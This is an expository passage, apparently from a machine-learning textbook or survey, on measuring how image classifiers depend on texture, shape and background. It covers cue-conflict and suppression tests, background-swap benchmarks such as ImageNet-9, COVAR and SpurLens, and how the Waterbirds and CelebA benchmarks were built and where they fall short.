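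The 81% also doesn't show that the network became better at recognizing shapes, since it could have changed in the way that separates C from A. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues measured this ability directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, so it can't succeed by recognizing the pieces alone. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs.

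ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.67% of the pairs. Training on stylized pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64. The best models were *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Only vision transformers with certain kinds of training did well. One trained on images and captions scored 77.78%, while one trained on category labels scored 23.61%, although their ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same.

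### Three objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict test pushed networks toward texture and people toward shape. They make three objections.

**The textures contain shapes.** The texture pictures also contain color, contours and parts of outlines. If a network answers "chair" because it recognizes a chair leg in a "chair texture" laid over a boat, the test counts that as a texture answer, even though the network used a shape. Geirhos and his coauthors acknowledged that their textures could contain small shapes, as in the picture of many bottles.

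**Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, including the background.** A CNN pools evidence from across the image, so the texture's category gets more support than the shape's. The same kind of difference in availability made networks favor the larger of two shapes in Hermann's experiments.

An earlier experiment supports this objection. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background of the conflict pictures to white. For each picture, they checked whether the network's internal features were closer to those of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 matched by shape about 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. All the other models also shifted toward shape.

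A white background removes texture and also makes the outline clearer, so the experiment changed both cues. An untrained ResNet-50 also matched by shape fairly often, which suggests that overlapping outlines explain part of the result. But when Tartaglini and colleagues placed the objects at random positions, all the models still chose shape more than half the time.

**The icons show shapes.** People answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which could plausibly have encouraged them to choose the shape when they had noticed both cues. Neither Burgert's group nor Tartaglini's repeated the conflict test with words instead of icons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

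People might also choose shape because the textures in the conflict pictures are harder for them to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, the participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. CNNs showed the opposite imbalance, identifying 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures. These percentages fell to 4% and 21% when the networks could answer with any ImageNet category. When answers are limited to 16 categories, the test may credit a network with its second choice, "cat", even though its first choice was "rabbit", which is not one of the 16.

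### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses when a cue is weakened. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and edited them in four ways:

- To disrupt large-scale shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
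- To weaken texture, they applied a *bilateral filter*, which smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges mostly intact.
- To remove color, they converted the picture to shades of gray.

Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose its category from an alphabetical list or could press a "not clear" button. The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

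| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
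| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. People kept 76% when local shape was disrupted. Modern training, which lasts longer and alters the training images more heavily, raised ResNet-50's score on this test to 62%, and ConvNeXtV2 reached 65%. Heavy reliance on local shape therefore isn't built into CNNs, though EfficientNet still showed it despite an elaborate training procedure.

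The gap between people and networks depends partly on the scoring. A network's answer counted only if the network gave that category a probability above 0.5, while people only had to click. When the researchers counted each network's top choice instead, the ranking of the cues didn't change, but ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36% and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied the lines onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8×8 grid, ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The lines therefore account for a large part of the drop in score at this setting, though they also interrupt some real contours. They mattered much less for ConvNeXtV2, which scored 91.1% with the lines alone and 34.7% with full shuffling.

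The main result also held on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, and it depended more on local shape in 88% of the categories. But the 38% loss without texture is substantial, and it suggests that texture matters more when a network has to tell apart many similar categories than when it only has to tell cats from trucks.

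### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Style transfer is hard to apply to a blood smear or a satellite picture, but shuffling, smoothing and graying work on any image. Burgert and his coauthors trained ResNet-50 on five collections from each of three fields. Because the collections have different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original pictures as 1:

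relative accuracy = (accuracy after editing − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing).

With four equally common categories, for example, a fall from 85% to 55% gives (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5.

- **Ordinary photographs:** Disrupting local shape did the most damage. Weakening texture or removing color had little effect on networks that had first trained on ImageNet.
- **Medical images:** Color was generally the most important cue, except in chest X-rays, which have none. The collections differed a lot, and texture mattered for tissue slides and blood cells but hardly for skin lesions.
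- **Remote sensing:** Networks depended more on texture than in the other two fields, and also lost accuracy without color. Many of the categories, such as farmland or residential areas, consist of a repeated pattern with no typical outline.

Texture is arguably a core feature of farmland, so a network that relies on it to recognize farmland has not necessarily learned a shortcut. Pretraining on ImageNet made the remote-sensing networks somewhat more sensitive to disrupted shape, and they lost up to 20% less performance when texture or color was weakened. Among networks trained on ordinary photographs, those trained from scratch also depended more on texture and color than those pretrained on ImageNet.

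### Do the two papers contradict each other?

The conflict test measures *preference*, meaning which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree, while suppression measures *reliance*, meaning how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. Suppose a classifier needs 2 points of evidence to answer correctly, and texture contributes 3 points for the right category and shape contributes 2. Removing either cue doesn't lower accuracy, because the other is enough. In a conflict picture, the classifier always chooses the texture's category, by 3 points to 2, so it has a shape bias of 0% but no reliance on texture.

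However, this difference alone doesn't explain why the tests give opposite results. If the classifier needed 3 points, it would fail without texture and succeed without shape, so both tests would point to texture. For the classifier to follow texture when the cues conflict, but do worse when shape is suppressed than when texture is, the strength of the cues must vary between pictures or the two tests must treat the cues differently. There is good evidence that the tests do.

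The tests differ partly in what counts as texture. A wheel or an eye is a local shape in Burgert's test, but may be part of the texture in a conflict picture. The two groups largely agree about large-scale shape. Geirhos and his coauthors concluded that CNNs classify by local textures instead of global shapes, and Burgert's ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the large-scale arrangement was scrambled. They disagree about which local information the network uses. Burgert's group also rejects the idea that CNNs are *inherently* biased toward texture, but Geirhos and his coauthors had already attributed the bias to ImageNet in 2018 and shown that different training could reverse it.

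The tests also differ in how strongly they alter each cue. Conflict pictures give texture extra space. Suppression has the opposite problem if shuffling destroys more useful information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by a fixed set of simple image measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

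J = spread between categories / spread within categories.

The damage done by an edit is 1 − J(edited)/J(original). If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which bends shapes, at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that texture is the more important cue.

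This reverses Burgert's result, but equalizing the damage may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which keeps neighboring parts together. Before any matching, four of the five CNNs already did worse with blurring than with warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy with blurring and 72% with warping. Ordinary blurring also weakens edges more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. A decisive comparison would apply the matching procedure to shuffling and the bilateral filter.

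The measurements in the two original papers are therefore compatible, but their titles claim more than the measurements establish. The conflict test does not show that ResNet-50 needs texture to recognize ordinary photographs, and the suppression test does not show that the model would follow shape over a misleading texture. So far, there is no single answer to whether ResNet-50 relies more on texture or on shape, because the result changes with the method used to disrupt shape.

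### Which test to use

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflicts and partial removal by testing pure shape and pure texture in separate pictures. The shape pictures show white contours on black, and the texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object. Each picture scores 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct category among all the network's categories, so second place scores 1/2. They average the scores for each type of picture, then divide the texture average by the sum of both averages to get a texture preference. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures.

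The near balance partly reflects the choice of categories. The researchers used ten categories that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognize by texture, such as strawberries. To validate the test, they applied it to classifiers trained with methods meant to encourage reliance on shape. It detected a shift toward shape, whereas Burgert's and Tartaglini's tests did not. This validation assumes that the training methods work as intended, and Doshi's results for stylized pictures give some reason to doubt that they do.

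| Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue wins when two cues disagree? | Cue conflict, as in Geirhos and colleagues | The pictures may present one cue more strongly, and the ratio hides how often the network recognizes either |
| How much accuracy depends on a cue in normal use? | Suppression, as in Burgert and colleagues | The edits may differ in strength and damage other cues |
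| Can the network recognize a category from one cue alone? | Separate shape and texture pictures, as in Kim and colleagues | The pictures look unlike photographs, and the result depends on the categories |
| Can the network use the arrangement of parts? | Rearranged pieces, as in Doshi and colleagues | The pictures are artificial and cover only nine categories |

The choice of test depends on which failures are likely in use. If a camera may produce blurred or gray pictures, a suppression test reproduces the problem directly. A conflict test is a closer match if a familiar cue may appear with the wrong object, or if an agent may encounter alarming wording in a permitted task. Shortcuts usually cause this second kind of failure, and a classifier that performs well without a cue can still be misled by it. Anyone running a conflict test should report the number of shape, texture and other answers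 along with the ratio, and check that both cues are recognizable and take up similar amounts of the picture.

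## Measuring how much a classifier depends on the background

Texture and shape are hard to separate because they belong to the same object. Backgrounds are easier to change independently, because researchers can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. They can then measure how much accuracy a classifier loses without the usual background, and how often a misleading background changes its answer.

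### Taking ImageNet pictures apart

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of tests called *ImageNet-9* from ImageNet photographs. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes (dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, musical instruments, primates and fish), so random guessing is right 11% of the time. They used software to separate objects from backgrounds, removed bad cutouts from the test set by hand, and made seven altered versions of the pictures. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each version after training on unaltered pictures of the nine classes.

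| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Background only, with a black box over the object | 34.0% |
| Background only, with strips of background over the object | 43.6% |
| Background with a black silhouette of the object | 55.8% |
| Object only, on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
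| Object on a background that is always from a different class | 71.2% |

The network correctly classified 43.6% of the pictures in which strips of background hid the object. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone, which scored between about 40% and 50% on ordinary photographs. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, although this experiment alone doesn't show that a normally trained network uses it.

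Some of that information comes from the editing, because the hidden area shows how large the object was, and size is a clue to the class. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures. The fair baseline for these tests may therefore be well above 11%.

### The background gap

To measure how much a network uses the background when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues define the *background gap*:

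background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds.

For the network in the table, this is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 percentage points.

Subtracting the random-background score from the same-class score keeps losses caused by image editing out of the measurement. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can cause errors by themselves. Pictures with same-class backgrounds have these flaws too, and the network loses 6.4 points on them compared with the original photographs. Subtracting from the score on the original photographs would give 96.3 − 75.6 = 20.7 points, which includes that loss.

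The correction may remove slightly too much. A same-class swap can put a duck in front of a forest from an owl photo, because both are birds, so part of the 6.4 points may reflect real dependence on a more specific background. The random backgrounds also make the gap smaller, since about one in nine comes from the right class by chance. When the background always comes from a different class, the gap is 18.7 points.

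Networks trained on the nine classes had gaps of 12.6 to 22.0 points, compared with 6.0 to 13.6 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the gap fell from 14.3 to 6.0. The cause is unknown. The researchers suspected ImageNet's narrower categories or its larger number of pictures, but in their experiments narrower categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and more pictures made no noticeable difference. Two networks of the same design may therefore have very different background gaps if they were trained on different data.

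### Worst cases and single pictures

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. One insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects. The 87.5% is a worst case over many backgrounds, not an error rate to expect in use. With randomly chosen backgrounds, a network of the same design got 75.6% right.

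They also estimated that a network needs the background for about 35% of pictures, because it classified these correctly in the original but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. This estimate does not control for the effect of editing the pictures. The network, which was trained on a smaller set, scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% with backgrounds from the same class and 53.6% with random ones. More than a third of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the new background came from the same class. The backgrounds in unedited photographs rarely caused errors. For only about 3% of photographs, the network misclassified the original but classified the object correctly on a random background.

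Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones did better on every version of the test, including the background-only pictures, so they were better at using backgrounds. But they were also less easily misled by backgrounds. Their advantage was greater on objects with misleading backgrounds, so the gap tended to shrink as accuracy rose.

### Degrees of mismatch

ImageNet-9 treats all wrong backgrounds alike, although a fox is less out of place in a wolf's forest than on a desk. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how the effect of a mismatch varies with its degree. To build their benchmark, *ImageNet-OOC1k*, they erased the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery and checked the results by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories into 260 of these scenes and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

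Their measure of mismatch comes from the last layer of a classifier, which holds a list of weights u for every category. Categories with similar weights respond to similar pictures. The distance between categories i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they ranked all the categories by their distance from the object that had originally been there.

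Average accuracy declined steadily as the distance grew. It fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, depending on the model, with a mean drop of 14.5 points. The decline appeared in CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, which is trained on images and captions. All the images compared were composites, so the decline doesn't include accuracy lost from pasting in general.

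Pasting could still distort the result if the more distant objects were smaller or badly cut out. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the composites, such as position, size and outline, and found almost no relation to distance (the largest correlation was 0.027). They then adjusted for position and size and for the average difficulty of each background and cutout. This reduced the mean fall by about a third, from 14.5 to 9.9 points, mostly because some cutouts are harder to recognize than others. The trend remained negative for all 35 models. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for visible edges around the objects made almost no further difference.

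The test may also be circular, because eight of the tested models helped to define the distance. Those eight fell by 15.4 points on average, but models from unrelated families still fell by 13.3. The researchers also built a distance from three networks that had learned their features without labels, adding a labeled final layer to each. With that distance, the mean fall was 12.0 points.

Accuracy declined with distance on average, but for 76 of the 260 backgrounds it tended to rise. Nature scenes produced most of the strong declines, while increases were more common in places such as roads and rooms. Nature scenes may be more strongly associated with particular objects, but the researchers did not test this.

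The result also depends on how mismatch is defined. When Bersch and colleagues ranked categories by how much their example pictures resembled each other, or by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, accuracy fell and then rose again. The steady decline therefore applies to categories that classifiers treat as different, and nobody has checked whether people would consider the same combinations mismatched.

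### Object information that does not reach the answer

A classifier can fail on an unusual background because it never detects the object, or because the background outweighs the object in the decision. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. The network also keeps a summary that collects information from all the patches and determines the answer. To see which category each patch supported, the researchers applied the network's final classification layer to each one, a technique called the *logit lens*.

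They labeled an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches supported the object's exact category. Such errors occurred in 14.1% of 75,000 composites and made up about a third of all the network's errors. The right category was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases and typically came second. In the last layer, the patches moved further toward the object while the summary moved away from it.

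To test whether the lost answers were recoverable, the researchers swapped the top two answers when their scores were close, the patches supporting the runner-up formed a tighter cluster, and the two categories were not too similar. The swap corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. However, the researchers had chosen the thresholds using the same pictures. The same rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other vision transformers.

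Most of the decline with distance came from errors in which few patches supported the object, so cases where the network detected an object and then lost it explain only a small part of the decline. A patch can support the object without showing any of it, because patches exchange information in every layer. In the clearest successes, 142 of the 196 patches supported the object's category, although objects covered about 10% of the average composite. The experiment shows that the information was in the network, as in the earlier cases where networks learned core features that their outputs hardly used. It doesn't establish why the summary lost that information, and the researchers didn't examine CNNs in this way.

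### CLIP and unusual habitats

CLIP can classify pictures *zero-shot*, without training on labeled examples of the task. It compares a picture with text for each category, such as "a photo of a swan", and picks the closest match. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that researchers had usually built background tests around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. Such tests could miss the shortcuts that CLIP learned from its own data.

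Their alternative, *CounterAnimal*, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that uses the collection, gives polar bears on grass as an example of an uncommon setting. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different designs and training data all learned to use the background as a shortcut, while the same backgrounds had little influence on networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP models relied on these shortcuts less when they were larger or trained on better data.

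However, the comparison favors the ImageNet networks. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal's two halves were chosen using CLIP's accuracy. A model with different weaknesses will look better on pictures selected because CLIP did poorly on them. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of cues and found the opposite ranking. CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, although it did worse with ambiguous category names such as "crane" and with text in the picture.

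CounterAnimal's two halves also contain different photographs, so they can differ in more than the background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used segmentation software to isolate objects before classifying them. This improved performance on CounterAnimal and four other background tests, so the background causes some errors. The improvement doesn't show how much of the difference in performance between CounterAnimal's halves comes from the background.

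Agarwal and colleagues tried to identify the cause of each error. They grouped similar patches of a picture into regions, blocked CLIP from using each region in turn, and measured how much the picture's match with the predicted category weakened. If the regions that mattered most lay in the background, they counted the error as background-driven. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy half of CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard half, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. These errors made up about 2.0% of all pictures in the easy half and 3.4% in the hard half, so they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

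This method may undercount the background's influence. If CLIP relies mainly on the cat but the background changes its answer from jaguar to cheetah, the method counts the error as a confusion between animals. To settle such a case, researchers need to test CLIP on the same animal against different backgrounds.

For their new benchmark, *COVAR*, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The accuracy of one standard CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, though some categories lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. On COVAR, 15.6% of errors were background-driven, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

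COVAR has no equivalent of the same-class swap, so the 23.8 points include any harm from the editing itself. In a supplement to the study, people gave the edits 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object. That rules out obvious damage, but flaws that people overlook can still affect a network.

Making the object smaller had the largest effect of any change. The same CLIP model got 25.0% of these pictures right, compared with 52.2% when only the background had changed. Background-driven errors rose to 33.9% of the total. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy about as much but hardly raised the share of background-driven errors. Across 18 CLIP-like models, larger ones were generally more accurate, but their errors were not reliably less background-driven.

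### Finding the cues automatically

All of these tests start with a suspicion about the background. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for cues in vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. For a target such as a fire hydrant, their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4, lists up to 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target. Further questions remove unsuitable suggestions, such as parts of the target itself.
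2. An object detector looks for each suggested cue in a large set of photographs and ranks them by its confidence that the cue is present.
3. The model under test answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the target is visible, for the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.
4. The *spurious gap* is the rate of "yes" answers with the cue minus the rate without it. The procedure keeps the cue with the largest gap.

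The gap measures how much the cue helps recognition when every photograph contains the target, and how often the cue leads the model to report an absent object when none of them do. The table gives averages on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Model | Target present: "yes" with cue | Target present: "yes" without cue | Target absent: "yes" with cue | Target absent: "yes" without cue |
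|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Across three photo collections, recognition was 5.9 to 20.4 points lower in photos without the cue. Cues can be objects as well as scenery. For example, a bird feeder was the cue most likely to make LLaVA report a bird that wasn't there.

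These gaps probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, because the procedure tries many cues and keeps the one with the largest gap on the same photographs. Some of that gap will be due to chance, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the gaps were larger than those from random rankings. The photographs are also unedited, so fire hydrants without a road nearby may be smaller or partly hidden, which would make them harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to the road. SpurLens is therefore best suited to finding candidate cues, which researchers can then test by changing only the cue.

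The researchers also tried telling the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds. The recognition gap rose from 6.2 to 8.2 points for Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 8.0 for LLaVA, but fell from 10.4 to 8.6 for Llama. Naming the strongest cue in the instructions didn't remove the gap either. A simple classifier trained directly on features from a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, had a similar gap. At least part of the problem therefore arises before the language model can act on an instruction.

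### Waterbirds without training

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three large general-purpose models on Waterbirds, none of which had been trained on it. For comparison, the last row shows a ResNet-50 after ordinary training on Waterbirds.

| Model | How it chose between "landbird" and "waterbird" | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
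|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | The name that matched the picture better | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3, a segmentation model | The name for which it marked the larger area | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | A written answer, with an instruction to ignore the background | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Trained on labeled examples | 74.9% | 93.6% |

Large-scale training alone didn't solve this task. Qwen3-VL did best of the three, but its score dropped considerably without the instruction to ignore the background. By contrast, a similar instruction had no consistent benefit in the SpurLens study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the Qwen3-VL version here reasons before it answers, so instructions may help some models and not others.

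CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 31.5% is not a general measure of its reliance on backgrounds. An older test in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) used a different version of CLIP, which recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, more than twice as high, so this version did better, but its accuracy on waterbirds was still 18.2 points lower on land than on water.

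The category names may also contribute to the low score. "Waterbird" can suggest a bird in water as easily as a group of species, and a model that matches pictures to captions gets no other description of the task. Roder and Schweighofer also ran CLIP on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in different landscapes. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Spawrious was between 79.6% and 92.4%. They attribute this to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to the lack of a strong link between breeds and landscapes.

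### When the background is useful evidence

The background can help identify an object, and people use it too, especially when the object is blurred or partly hidden. Bersch and colleagues measured how much it helps classifiers by placing ImageNet objects on black, white or random-noise backgrounds. The models scored about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, and the choice of backdrop made little difference. Some of this loss may come from cutting the objects out, since the comparison has no same-class control. Still, a classifier that ignored all context might be considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs.

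Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how often the background misleads. The ImageNet-9 results allow a rough calculation if we treat the score on black, 84.1%, as the accuracy without any help from the background. A same-class background then adds 5.8 points, and a background from a different class takes away 12.9. If a share q of the pictures have a misleading background, using the background raises average accuracy as long as

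5.8 × (1 − q) > 12.9 × q,

which holds when q is below about 31%. The exact threshold means little, because a black background is itself unfamiliar to the network. But the tradeoff is the same as in the cow-and-camel table.

The COVAR results for small objects fit this view. When an object takes up only a few pixels, it is reasonable to give the surroundings more weight, even though this causes some extra errors. It is harder to defend classifying a plainly visible dog as an insect. The relevant questions for a developer are therefore how well the classifier performs on clearly visible objects in the wrong surroundings, how often such pictures will occur in use, and how serious each error will be.

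## Building a spurious-correlation benchmark and judging its validity

The background tests described so far examine finished classifiers. To compare training methods, researchers need training pictures with a known shortcut and test pictures with enough exceptions to show whether a classifier relies on it. A *benchmark* combines these pictures with a score for ranking the methods. Waterbirds and CelebA are two of the most widely used benchmarks. Waterbirds is easier to inspect because its creators assembled every picture themselves.

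### From bird photographs to Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues combined two existing collections. One was CUB, a set of bird photographs that records each bird's species and exact outline. The other was Places, a set of photographs of scenes. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They labeled a bird "waterbird" if its species was a seabird, such as an albatross, gull or tern, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe. All other birds became "landbirds".
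2. They kept CUB's official division into training and test pictures, then set aside a random 20% of the training pictures as a *validation set*, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
3. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a new background. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.
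4. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each kind on each background.

*SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) list the same number of pictures for every group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
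| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Some later papers swap the labels. The table in Idrissi and colleagues, for example, lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, but the original paper identifies the group of 56 as waterbirds on land. The counts are consistent with the original paper. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, there should be about 1,120 waterbirds, which is close to the total of 1,113 (56 + 1,057). Swapping the names doesn't change any accuracy score, but it gives the wrong idea of which birds are rare, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

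A classifier could ignore the bird and predict "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background. It would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95.0%. The other 240 pictures make up the two minority groups, where its accuracy would be 0%. Always predicting "landbird" would be right for 76.8% of the training pictures, so using the background adds about 18 points to the accuracy available from the imbalance between the two kinds of bird.

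### Balanced test sets and weighted averages

On the test set, the background rule scores exactly 50%, because half of the birds of each kind are on the wrong background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set to get enough pictures in the rare groups. If the test set had kept the training proportions, about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would have been on land instead of 642.

Balancing has a side effect. The plain average over the test set no longer estimates how well the classifier would do on pictures like those it was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set:

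average accuracy = Σ (n_g / n) × a_g,

where n_g is the number of training pictures in group g, n is the total number of training pictures, and a_g is the test accuracy in that group. The table works this out for an imaginary classifier.

| Group | Test accuracy | Weight in the reported average | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
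| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Average | | 96.9% | 86.8% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.9% with the training weights and 86.8% without them. Roder and Schweighofer report the unweighted average because some of their experiments use different groups for training and testing. Their average of 93.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds is therefore not comparable with the 97.3% in the original paper.

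Few developers would have a balanced validation set like this one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that developers would typically split their available data at random, so the validation set would be as skewed as the training set. They balanced it to compare training methods with stable settings, and they expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier without it.

### Errors in the pictures and labels

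*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found two faults in Waterbirds. Some background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some species were also labeled incorrectly. After the researchers removed the pictures with extra birds and corrected the labels, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% originally reported. The corrections may not explain the whole increase, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ordinary training and extensive tuning.

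The label errors also made a harder version of Waterbirds look easier than the original in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). In the harder version, which the researchers created, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. A network trained with group DRO, a method that minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, scored 91.7% in the worst group on this version and 90.6% on the original. The researchers attributed this to three landbird species labeled "waterbird". With corrected labels, the score on the original was 94.1%, higher than on the harder version.

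A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests which species these are. It marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a landbird. The names of the three birds marked as waterbirds contain the letters "tern", so an automatic search for terns may have caused the error.

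Although the error involves only three of CUB's 200 species, it would affect about 7% of the smaller class. CUB has about 59 pictures per species, so roughly 177 of the 2,663 pictures labeled "waterbird" would have the wrong label. A classifier that sorted every bird correctly would score only about 93% in the waterbird groups. Differences between methods that score above 90% on the original labels may therefore reflect how well they learned the labeling mistakes.

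### What CelebA and Spawrious control

CelebA's photographs are real, so researchers can't create more examples of a rare group such as blond men. Its spurious attribute is gender as an annotator perceived it.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
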